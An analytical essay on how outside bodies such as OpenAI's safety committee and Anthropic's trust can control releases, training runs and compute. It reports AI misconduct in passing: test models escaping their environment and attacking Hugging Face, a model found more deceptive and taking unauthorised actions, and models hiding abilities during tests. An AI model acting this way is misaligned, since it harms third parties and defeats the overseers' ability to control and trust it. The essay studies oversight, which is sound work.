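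It is less clear what happens if the committee does nothing. The power to halt a release is a veto, so a model would go ahead unless the committee objected. But under the memorandum, the foundation and the company are also to sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. That sounds more like a joint decision, in which a release would have to wait for the committee's approval. OpenAI hasn't published the contract.

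The best evidence of what the committee does is the testimony of its chair, Zico Kolter, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, quotes Kolter as saying that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice. He said it had asked for information before its "final review" many other times, which had also delayed a model, and that nobody had pushed back. That the committee has a final review suggests that launches wait for it in practice.

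This is a rare case of real power over releases at a frontier developer. But the description comes from Kolter, who leads the committee, and the public account of his testimony leaves out which models were delayed and for how long. Asking for more time is also easier than refusing a release for good.

### Rules that OpenAI writes for itself

The committee's power to ignore thresholds matters because OpenAI sets them. According to Not For Private Gain, as of September 2026 OpenAI had not updated its Preparedness Framework since April 2025, so the framework didn't mention the committee's power to halt releases or the split between the foundation and the company. The framework also lacked safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities, the most dangerous level, although OpenAI had already said its Astra model might have reached that level in hacking. In August, OpenAI promised to update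 the framework.

In May 2026, OpenAI published another framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's AI safety law, SB 53, and the European code of practice. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version. It mostly covers models that OpenAI releases to outsiders, and it omits the promise to stop developing a model that reaches the critical level. OpenAI can be penalized under SB 53 for violating this weaker document, so it has less legal reason to follow the stronger one.

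A company's own rules can leave it unclear whether a release is allowed, as in a dispute that predates the new document. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI broke its framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them first. Fortune (2026) reported in February that penalties could run into the millions if an investigation upheld the claim. The committee could have required a clearer answer before the launch, whereas a regulator can impose a fine only afterward.

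But some of the most dangerous decisions don't involve a release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 27 June, staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that there was no need to stop them. After the models crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI fixed it and resumed its hacking tests three days later. A veto over public releases would not have stopped these tests. The committee's remit also covers "model development", so it could probably have ordered a halt if it had known enough.

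### How firmly does the agreement bind OpenAI?

Neither side can end the California agreement without the other's written consent, and a San Francisco court settles disputes. The committee is therefore mandatory, unlike xAI's benefit-corporation status, which xAI abandoned.

OpenAI must notify the attorney general before making a material change to the committee's authority, but the clause doesn't expressly require the attorney general's approval. The attorney general could argue in court that the change broke OpenAI's promise that the committee "will continue to have" its power. OpenAI could reply that a duty to give notice of changes would make little sense if it couldn't make any.

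The foundation must also give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company or a serious reduction in the rights attached to its special shares. The attorney general can hire experts to review such a plan at the foundation's expense. The foundation can appoint directors only while it holds those shares, and its own board decides whether to give them up.

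Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, reached a parallel settlement. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance among the conditions. This condition may cover changes that California's clause does not, such as replacing the committee's members without changing its authority.

OpenAI might also ask for different terms. In June 2026 a commentator named Fried told Fortune (2026) that the foundation still had a veto on safety. But if the structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price, Fried wouldn't be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement. An official choosing between a weaker committee and a failed share sale by a large Californian employer would be under a good deal of pressure.

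The strongest condition may be the one on directors' duties. On safety and security, OpenAI's directors may consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation have to balance the two, so a director who wanted to delay a profitable model would have a stronger legal position at OpenAI. However, OpenAI hasn't said publicly which decisions count as safety and security. If it treated a launch date as a commercial matter, the rule might not apply.

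### Who sits on OpenAI's committee?

The California agreement reserves only one seat on the committee, the chair, for an outsider. The chair must be a director of the foundation who isn't on the company's board, but can observe the board's meetings. The agreement doesn't bar executives from the other seats, so Altman could in principle rejoin the committee.

According to Not For Private Gain, every foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board before September 2026. Bret Taylor chairs both boards. Two newer directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are large enough customers for OpenAI to profile them on its website. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the settlement gives the foundation much more control than earlier proposals did. But she says of directors who sit on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled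 by the potential for profits".

Both states gave OpenAI a year to have at least one more director who served only the foundation. On 9 September 2026 it appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would join the committee and attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. The appointment appears to meet the condition, although California's text asks for a "current" director, which could mean someone already on the board in 2025.

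Christiano is a critic of the industry. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026) reports him saying that AI companies, including OpenAI, aren't on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. But he also advises the US government's AI testing centre, where he will have to stay out of OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. His appointment may therefore have strengthened OpenAI's committee and weakened the government's testing team. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) also reports criticism that AI companies hire officials to influence regulation.

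Even together, Kolter and Christiano might not be able to stop a release. If the committee had five members and decided by majority, the other three, who would all sit on the company's board as well, could outvote them. OpenAI hasn't published the document defining the committee's authority, so outsiders can't check how its votes work. The foundation's board, most of whose members also oversee the company, could presumably replace committee members too.

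### How Anthropic's trust gets its power

The main power of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is to elect and remove four of the company's seven directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the plan was for the Trust to elect more directors over time. The Trust has no committee that reviews models.

Anthropic became a listed company on 19 November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, describes five classes of shares:

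| Class | Main holders | What the shares vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | 49.9% of general shareholder votes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few special matters |
| F | Seven founders, through a jointly owned company | 50.1% of general votes, including the election of three directors |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it |
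| T | The trust | Election and removal of four directors |

The trust and the founders vote on different things, so their voting power shouldn't be added together. The founders' 50.1% doesn't count when the trust chooses its four directors, and the trust can't vote with shareholders on most other matters.

Each founder has one vote on how to use their joint share, so any four of the seven can control it, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. The founders' Class A shares listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* total about 1.7 billion, roughly a tenth of the company. If no majority of the founders agrees, the joint share's votes follow those of the Class A shareholders, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). The joint share disappears once the joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days,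 while the trust's share has no end date.

### Who chooses the trustees?

The trust has five seats, and Lichtenberg reports that four were filled in October 2026. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. The two who joined in 2026 are Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs.

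Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, whose founders helped choose the first trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms, so the others can replace a colleague when the term ends. As with Meta's Oversight Board, nobody outside can replace members who have grown too close to management.

According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement were still unpublished in October. The trust agreement may contain further rules on selecting and removing trustees, and the voting agreement might limit whom the trust can elect.

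The trust can lose its board majority when a seat is empty. A director elected by the trust resigned in May 2026, and loops found that the trust still hadn't chosen a replacement on 7 October. The board then had three directors elected by the trust and three by shareholders. Under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. Amodei also approves releases, so if the two groups had disagreed over one, he could have decided whether the board overruled him. The trust could have prevented this at any time by filling the seat.

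### Does the trust or the board vote on a release?

Anthropic's prospectus gives the trust no vote on individual models. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the prospectus explicitly denies the trustees any authority over day-to-day management or strategy. Kevin Frazier, a law lecturer at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen any explicit requirement for Anthropic to let its board decide on a release.

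Anthropic's release policy gives the board and the trust a vote only when a comparison with rivals' risks plays a major role in the decision. For example, if executives argued that a dangerous model would do little extra harm because a competitor had already released a similar one, either body could stop the release by withholding its approval.

This is a true joint decision, but it covers only a narrow set of releases. The executives who write the case for a release presumably also judge how much the comparison matters, so they could keep many decisions from reaching either body. The rule is also in a company policy, which is easier to change than a charter.

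In every other case, the trust has to act through directors. If the trustees thought an approved model was too dangerous, they could advise the executives to wait. If the executives refused, the trustees could ask the four directors they had elected to call a board vote. Four of the seven votes would be enough to order a halt or dismiss the chief executive, which the trust can't do itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. If those directors also refused, the trust could replace them.

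The release would go ahead while the trust was replacing directors, since nothing requires Anthropic to delay it. A new director would also have to learn about the model and make their own judgement, because directors owe their duties to Anthropic, not to the trust. Anthropic's directors must balance safety against shareholders' returns, whereas OpenAI's must leave returns out of safety decisions. The power to replace directors is therefore better suited to changing a company's direction than to stopping a release planned for next week.

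The board could make itself more useful if four directors voted to change the policy to require its approval for every release above a certain level of risk. A late or divided vote would then hold up the model. Anthropic's board already has a safety and risk committee, which KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* says consists of Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. The trust elected both, according to loops, who inferred this in Liddell's case. Giving this committee a formal veto would be a small change to the rules, but it would let two people whom the trust can remove block a release that management wants.

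### Can the founders change the trust?

Critics doubted the trust's power long before the listing. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The charter that loops examined gave other shareholders no way to override the trust and required the trust's consent to convert its special share. Any way to dismantle the trust therefore had to be in the unpublished agreement.

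*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's detailed reading of the prospectus, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees vote through their Class E shares, almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. Once the founders' special share disappears, the Class E shares do too, and the trust then has much more control.

Stokel-Walker describes changes to the structure as very difficult because they need agreement from several groups. This protects the trust from a chief executive acting alone and from outside investors, but much less when the founders and staff are united. If the trust blocked a model that nearly everyone at Anthropic wanted to release, those people could have the votes to change the trust's powers. Employees can unite quickly against outsiders, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023 when they demanded Altman's return.

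The trust would probably be safer if it could be overruled only after a long delay.

 A year's wait before any change took effect, for instance, would let the trust hold back a model while tempers cooled.

### Independent members without a constituency

Anthropic's trustees, and Kolter and Christiano at OpenAI, are closer to independent members than representative ones because the public didn't choose them and can't remove them, even though they may care a great deal about the public. OpenAI's foundation directors have a legal duty to the nonprofit's "public beneficiaries", but those beneficiaries have no vote.

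Neither company reserves a seat for workers, users or the public. Anthropic's Class E shares come closest, giving employees a vote on a few matters, but they carry no right to name a director, and employees who pledged more stock get more votes. The shares mostly let employees help the founders change the rules, whereas the workers' chamber Ferreras proposes would give staff a veto over major decisions.

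The companies can make a reasonable case for this. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company wants trustees with no financial stake in it, so that they can weigh the public's interests alongside those of stockholders. Representatives of employees or customers would often have interests of their own. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Anthropic's prospectus calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Founders who can't lose a shareholder vote can hold back a profitable model without fearing a revolt by investors.

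That argument depends on the founders wanting to hold it back. The same votes would protect them if they became less careful, and only the trust's directors could then stand in their way. Frazier calls the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Thezvi questions the trustees' expertise, since the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Bernanke knows a lot about running an independent institution, but that won't help him much in judging whether a model has hidden its abilities during a test.

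OpenAI's defenders can point to more specific powers. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told KPBS (2025) that the restructuring gave the safety committee a "pretty active role". Not For Private Gain calls the restructuring a major loss for the public but says the committee's authority is worth defending. It also criticizes the committee for consisting of part-time directors and having no known staff of its own.

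### Who held back models in autumn 2026?

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had planned to launch the model in October. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that, in tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes did things that users hadn't authorised.

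OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explained the decision to scrap the release. Neither Rai nor Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* mentions the Safety and Security Committee. On the public evidence, the company made this decision itself, a day before its developer conference and two months after it disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

The committee may still have influenced the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. Executives who expect a refusal have good reason to withdraw a model before anyone votes, and Kolter's testimony suggests that a few awkward questions can delay a launch. But the attack, the bad publicity and sincere worry about the test results could each explain the decision without the committee, so it would be a mistake to count this as a case of outsiders blocking a release.

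Anthropic announced its pause two months later, on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei wrote that the company would not generally release new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It would also delay training its next model. Under the company's policy, he and the Responsible Scaling Officer could hold back a release without asking the board or the trust.

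The pause is evidence against the view that companies never give up revenue for safety. A month earlier, thezvi had read the prospectus as a sign that Anthropic would slow down only if the rest of the industry did. However, the policy that lets two executives hold back a model normally also lets them release it. If they ended the pause before the filters were good enough, the trust would have to get four directors to reverse the decision.

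### How a government order compares

The US government has acted more forcefully to stop a model than either company's outsiders have. In June 2026, it stopped Anthropic's Fable 5 with an order that required no board seat or vote, and OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

A government can also act when a company's directors and executives all agree, which is when an inside body is least likely to object. But the order against Fable 5 came after people had started using the model. OpenAI's committee can ask for more tests before launch and delay a model even if it is below every official threshold.

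The two powers also differ in how much the public can see of their use. Fable 5's users could see that it was no longer available, and journalists could ask officials why. The two models that OpenAI's committee formally delayed remain unnamed, so outsiders cannot compare the committee's reasons with what happened after OpenAI released the models.

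## Can outside members control money and computing power?

A board can vote on a release because it happens on a particular day, but companies make decisions about money and computing power continuously. Managers divide chips among teams every day, and a new model may grow out of hundreds of small experiments that no director hears about. By the time a project is big enough to reach the board, the company may already have signed a contract for the computing power.

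Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Of this, $2.38 billion went to serving paying customers and at least $5.93 billion to training, research and internal use. All of this work draws on one pool of computing power, and Anthropic hasn't said how it divides the pool. If a budget grouped training, research and internal use under one line called "research", a director who approved that line would have approved about two thirds of the spending without knowing what it was for.

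### What long contracts leave open

Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic has bought computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Outsiders who joined its board in January would probably find most of that year's capacity already paid for or promised.

Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. If it uses less, it pays the difference, and it can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaks the contract. Its purchase and lease commitments, most of them for computing, total $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the year from October 2026, more than four times the company's revenue in the third quarter.

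Most customers have made no such commitment to Anthropic. Many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Directors who slowed the company's growth would therefore have to explain how it would pay its bills. They would have some financial leeway, because the company had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to thezvi.

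Amazon's contract with Anthropic constrains the company's spending more firmly than the Long-Term Benefit Trust does, even though Amazon has no votes and no board seat. Amazon has also agreed to provide up to $15 billion in instalments as Anthropic reaches set levels of computing capacity, which gives Anthropic another reason to keep expanding.

But these contracts mainly fix how much computing power Anthropic pays for, so a board could move chips from training to safety research without breaching them. It could also delay a training run and use the chips to serve customers. Their demand has exceeded what Anthropic can supply, so the delay might even bring in money for a while.

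### Four places for a board to act

| Decision | What outsiders could do | How the company could get round them |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | Refuse the total for research and computing | Put risky projects under broad headings |
| Large training run | Withhold consent until the company meets conditions | Split the run into smaller ones |
| Share reserved for safety | Insist on a minimum amount of computing power | Relabel ordinary research as safety work |
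| Major contract | Review it before anyone signs | Sign before the board's powers begin |

A veto over the annual budget looks like the strongest of these powers, but it may be too strong to use. Anthropic's computing bill nearly quadrupled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. If a rejected budget had left the previous year's spending limit in force, the company would have had to cut its planned computing spending by almost three quarters. Outsiders who objected to one project would have to threaten the whole company, and management might reasonably expect them to back down. A threat to veto a single training run would be more believable because it would do less damage.

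### Germany's lists of transactions that need consent

Section 111(4) of the German Stock Corporation Act offers a model for such a veto. It bars the supervisory board from managing the company, but it requires the company's charter or the board to list kinds of transactions that need the board's consent. These lists commonly include acquisitions, large investments and large loans. Until 2002, the list was optional.

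Management needs the board's consent before it acts, so a transaction is held up if the board doesn't respond. If the board refuses, management can ask the shareholders to override the refusal, which takes three quarters of the votes cast. The charter can't change that majority. Under a similar rule at Anthropic, the founders, who hold 50.1% of general votes, would need about half of the other votes to override a refusal.

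An AI developer's list could include, for example, any training run above 10²⁶ computing operations and any computing contract worth more than $1 billion. A threshold in operations works better than one in dollars, because a fixed sum buys more computing as prices fall. But better training methods let a company build a more capable model with the same number of operations, so someone would have to revise the threshold regularly.

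On a German board with equal seats for shareholders and workers, the shareholders' side can use the chair's casting vote to keep an item off the list of transactions that need the board's consent, or to approve a transaction that every worker representative opposes. To give outsiders control over large training runs, a law would itself have to put those runs on the list and require some of the outsiders' votes for consent.

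Another weakness of the German rule is that the duty to get consent applies only inside the company, so a contract that managers sign without the board's consent normally still binds the company. The board can dismiss the managers and the company can claim damages, but these remedies would do little to offset a $110 billion computing commitment. An AI law could close this gap by making large computing contracts conditional on the board's approval and requiring the cloud provider to check that the board had given it.

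Like each of Ferreras's two chambers, a board with this right could block decisions but not order new ones. Outside members could still bargain by agreeing to a training run only if management first put more computing power into safety research.

### How a company could split a training run

Suppose a developer has $10 billion a year for computing, and its board must approve any training run that costs more than $500 million. Management wants to build a model for $1.2 billion. It spends $450 million on a first round of training, another $450 million on further training with new data, and $300 million on reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and the training process rewards success. Management can build the model without a board vote because each stage costs less than $500 million.

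The remedy is to count related runs together. The rule could treat two runs as related if one starts from the other's weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) or learns from the other's output. The total would then pass the threshold during the second stage, but the company would already have spent at least $450 million, and managers would argue that stopping would waste it. It would be better to make managers estimate the cost of the whole model and get consent before the first stage, then ask again if the cost rose by more than, say, a tenth.

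This rule needs a limit, because most new models build on earlier ones in some way, and a strict reading could count everything a company had ever trained as a single run. One possible limit is to restart the count after each approval. If the board approved the $1.2 billion model and the company later spent $100 million improving it, the board would not vote again until spending on the later work passed $500 million.

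The threshold would still miss small experiments. If the developer spent $3 billion a year on 3,000 unrelated experiments at $1 million each, none would come near it, though the company might learn more from them together than it did from the big run. Only a ceiling on total research computing would cover them.

A board could also release the money for a large run in stages, much as Amazon pays Anthropic in instalments, but with safety tests as the milestones. Chinese ethics committees can suspend a running project, but only if their members vote to do so. With staged funding, the run would stop unless the board voted to continue.

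### Stanford made grants wait

Stanford University has tried a small version of this. Its Ethics and Society Review withheld grants for AI research until researchers satisfied a panel. In 2021, the computer scientist Michael Bernstein and his colleagues, who designed the review, described its first year.

Applicants to a Stanford AI funding programme had to submit a short statement with their proposal on how the project might harm society and what they would do about it. After the programme had chosen which projects it wanted to fund on scientific merit, a panel of academics from several fields read those projects' statements. The panel could clear a project, or send questions and suggestions and discuss them with the researchers. The university released the money only after the panel had finished.

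The panel handled 41 proposals in that first year. It most often raised possible harm to minority groups, but also asked about data that left people out and research that others could misuse. Of the researchers who answered the follow-up survey, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again.

The result is encouraging because the panel got changes early, when a research plan is easy to alter. But the researchers were reporting on themselves, and someone who hopes for another grant from the same programme has a reason to speak well of it. The panel members also worked for Stanford, so they were outsiders to the projects but not to the institution. And an academic can wait a few weeks for a grant more easily than a developer can leave billions of dollars' worth of chips idle. The review suggests that withholding money can start a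 useful discussion, but it was not designed to restrain a company that badly wants to go ahead.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, over the next four years.

In May 2024, Fortune cited people familiar with the team who said it had never received close to that amount and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned that month and wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then dissolved the team, less than a year after announcing it.

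The wording of the promise was very ambiguous. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, then used 100 units in the first year, 200 in the second, 400 in the third and 800 in the fourth. Giving the team 20 units in total would have meant 1.3% of the 1,500 units used, while giving it 20 units every year would have meant 5.3%. Both are far below the 20% that many people probably thought OpenAI had announced.

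Nobody outside OpenAI could easily enforce the promise, because the company made it in a blog post and not in a contract or charter. The nonprofit board that controlled the company at the time could have ordered management to keep it, but there is no public sign that it did. The team's two leaders could complain or resign, and both eventually left.

A board could enforce a promise of computing power for safety work only if the promise stated a share of all computing power used each quarter and someone independent measured it. Breaking the promise would also need a consequence, such as a ban on starting large training runs while the safety team was owed computing time. Even then, the company could stretch the meaning of "safety". Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that alignment covers both how well a model follows its users' instructions and whether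 it respects human values. Work that makes a chatbot more obedient, and therefore easier to sell, could count towards the quota. Outside members would need the final say on what counted as safety work.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

In November 2026 Anthropic held back a large training run. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that pretraining of the next model, in which it learns from huge amounts of data, would start at least six weeks late, in January. The company wanted to make its weights harder to steal and to improve the model's alignment. Amodei said it could wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

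Anthropic also moved people to work on alignment, security and related problems. Nolan reports that dozens of technical staff had already moved, and that more than 100 others were joining them from the teams that build the models. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that smaller-scale research continued.

There is no public evidence that the board or the trust made this decision. Nolan attributes it to the company and mentions neither body. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called the company's steps "voluntary and unilateral". Directors may well have discussed the delay in private, and a majority of them could have ordered one. If management said it was satisfied in January and the trustees disagreed, the trustees would have to work through the directors, as they would to stop most releases.

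OpenAI's management also stopped training in 2026, after its models attacked Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said the breach had forced the company to pause. So executives sometimes give up training time without an outside veto, at least when they are worried enough.

Anthropic had already disclosed in its share prospectus in October that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month, and warned that such delays could reduce revenue and help competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post by Tech Trenches, treats the prospectus and the later announcement as describing the same delay. It objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or can check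 when the work is good enough to begin. But it accepts that the schedule probably did change, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That risk gives investors some protection against invented delays, but the law doesn't let anyone outside the company prolong a delay.

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after the announcement. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence that investors welcome caution.

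### Six weeks late, or three days?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week delay would slow the arrival of dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days, according to *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is probably so small because Anthropic can keep looking for better training methods during the delay and use them when the run begins.

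Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable. Lifland predicts that keeping this rule through the coming period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A short wait that applies to every model would thus do more than one longer wait before a single training run. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

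All these figures come from a model of how AI might speed up its own development, and they are very uncertain. The AI Futures Project also favours a much longer pause, so it has little reason to consider six weeks significant. More importantly, the number of days of delay doesn't measure the whole benefit, because extra time that stops someone from stealing an AI model is worth having even if the next model arrives on nearly the same date.

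Still, the estimate suggests that a consent list for large training runs may be a weak control, because outside members could win every vote on those runs and barely slow the company down. Lifland would rather cap the computing power used for AI research than block individual models that pass a capability threshold. A board could set such a cap in the annual budget, and the cap would cover the thousands of small experiments as well as the large runs.

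A cap or a waiting period needs daily monitoring. Anthropic's 14-day rule exempts safety work, and Tech Trenches complains that the company itself decides what counts as safety work. A board that meets a few times a year couldn't check those decisions. Stix and colleagues would pair their proposed board overseeing internal use with a permanent team inside the company, which would use technical monitoring and human review to enforce the rules on how staff use unreleased models. That team could also record which projects used the chips, provided that it reported to the outside members and management couldn't cut its budget.

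## How much can outside members know?

A team that records how a company uses its chips could tell outside members what the company did last month. To decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, outside members would also need to understand the model. The staff who built it understand it best, and they often want to release it. This gap in knowledge, which economists call information asymmetry, can leave outside members unsure how to vote.

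### The right to decide and control over the decision

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a principal (such as a board) and an agent (such as a manager) choose one of several projects or none. Neither knows the projects' payoffs at first, but each can try to learn them, and more effort makes learning them more likely. Some projects are so bad that picking one at random would be worse than doing nothing.

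If the board learns what the projects are worth, it picks its own favourite, whatever the manager recommends. If only the manager learns this, the manager proposes their own favourite and the board approves it. Let B be the board's gain from its favourite project, E the chance that the board becomes informed and e the chance that the manager does. The manager's favourite gives the board a fraction α of B on average. Before subtracting the cost of its own effort, the board can expect

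EB + (1 − E)eαB.

If the board has a 20% chance of being informed and the manager has a 90% chance, the manager makes the decision 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9), even though the board holds all the formal authority.

This result depends on α being above zero. An uninformed board approves the proposal because it expects, on average, to do better than with no project. Aghion and Tirole note an exception when one of the projects would harm the principal and the agent can supply evidence that the principal can check. The principal can then refuse to approve anything until the evidence rules out the harmful project. This exception fits AI releases better than the main result does, because a dangerous release could harm the public far more than a safe one would benefit it.

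Real authority shifts towards the manager when a board has too many matters to oversee, because it learns less about each one. It can also shift when several people share the benefits of a good decision. Each may leave the reading to the others, so six outside members won't necessarily study a test report more carefully than two. Urgency has the same effect. Aghion and Tirole observe that company directors usually have to rubber-stamp an annual report if they get involved only when it arrives.

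In the model, urgency works because the principal loses money by waiting. Outside members without shares lose nothing personally when a launch is delayed, so they have less reason to hurry. But this helps only if the launch has to wait for them.

Close supervision also has a drawback, because a manager who expects to be overruled has less reason to investigate. At an AI company, this could mean fewer tests, so requiring specific tests by law would be safer than relying on managers' curiosity.

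### Why executives might tell a tougher board less

Managers also decide what to pass on. Adams and Ferreira (2005), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, model a board that advises and monitors the chief executive. The chief executive knows which set of projects is worth studying. The directors have time to study only one set, so they learn nothing useful unless they know which one matters. Knowing this lets them give better advice, but it also gives them more reason to overrule the chief executive, who enjoys being in control.

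The more independent the directors are, the less it costs them to intervene. The chief executive shares information when

V₀ − V₁ ≥ I × V₁ × (b − V₁).

Here V₀ is the chief executive's uncertainty without good advice, V₁ is the uncertainty that remains with it, I is the board's independence on a scale from 0 to 1, and b is how much the chief executive values control. The left side is the gain from better advice. The right side is the expected loss from more interference, adjusted because an informed board interferes sensibly.

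Suppose V₀ is 0.083 and V₁ is 0.016. The chief executive shares information even with a fully independent board if b is 4, but stops sharing once the board's independence passes about 0.5 if b is 8. In the second case, shareholders might do better with a friendlier board that hears more.

This is a serious argument against filling a board with tough outsiders, but it applies only if the chief executive is free to withhold information. Adams and Ferreira assume that directors can't write a contract that punishes silence, partly because they may not know what information they need. A law that listed the documents a board must receive would remove some of that freedom. Adams and Ferreira also measure success by shareholder value, and the public might prefer a tougher board than shareholders would choose.

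If one body advises the chief executive and another monitors, the chief executive can speak openly to the advisers, and the monitors can be fully independent without discouraging that openness. However, the monitors may receive very little information. Adams and Ferreira quote a source that describes the flow of information to supervisory boards in many German companies as "sparse". They conclude that more independence won't improve oversight unless the board also gets better access to information.

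### What a better test is worth

Suppose one release in ten is dangerous, and a safety report never flags a safe model. The company's report catches 40% of the dangerous models, while an independent test catches 90%. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous, with these results:

| | Company's report | Independent test |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models flagged | 40 | 90 |
| Dangerous models with a clean report | 60 | 10 |
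| Safe models with a clean report | 900 | 900 |
| Chance that a model with a clean report is dangerous | 6.25% | About 1.1% |
| What a board does if it accepts at most a 5% risk | Refuses all 1,000 | Approves 910, refuses 90 |

If the board relies on the company's report, it has to refuse every model, including 900 safe ones, because 60 of the 960 models with clean reports are dangerous. If it relies on the independent test, it can approve every model with a clean report, because only 10 of those 910 are dangerous. The members have the same votes and are equally cautious in both cases.

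If the board accepted a 7% risk, it would approve all 960 models with clean reports from the company, including 60 dangerous ones. The board would then be close to Aghion and Tirole's rubber stamp, since it would follow management's report in every case. Lay members can decide how much risk to accept, but they also need to know how many dangerous models receive clean reports, and a company has little reason to publicize that figure.

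A test that caught 53% of dangerous models would just meet the 5% limit. Two reports that each caught 40% would also meet it if their misses were independent. Together they would miss 36 of the 100 dangerous models, leaving a 3.8% chance of danger after two clean reports. If both missed the same models, the second report would add nothing and the risk would stay at 6.25%. A board may therefore gain more from a test that works differently from the company's than from a more polished version of the same test.

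The default rule affects how much the company reveals. If releases must wait for approval, the company loses its 900 safe launches when its report is poor, so it has a strong reason to supply better evidence. A vague report helps the company if releases go ahead unless the board objects, because outsiders may never find enough evidence to justify an objection. But management might not believe a threat to refuse every release, just as it might not believe a threat to veto the whole budget.

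### Community members on research ethics committees

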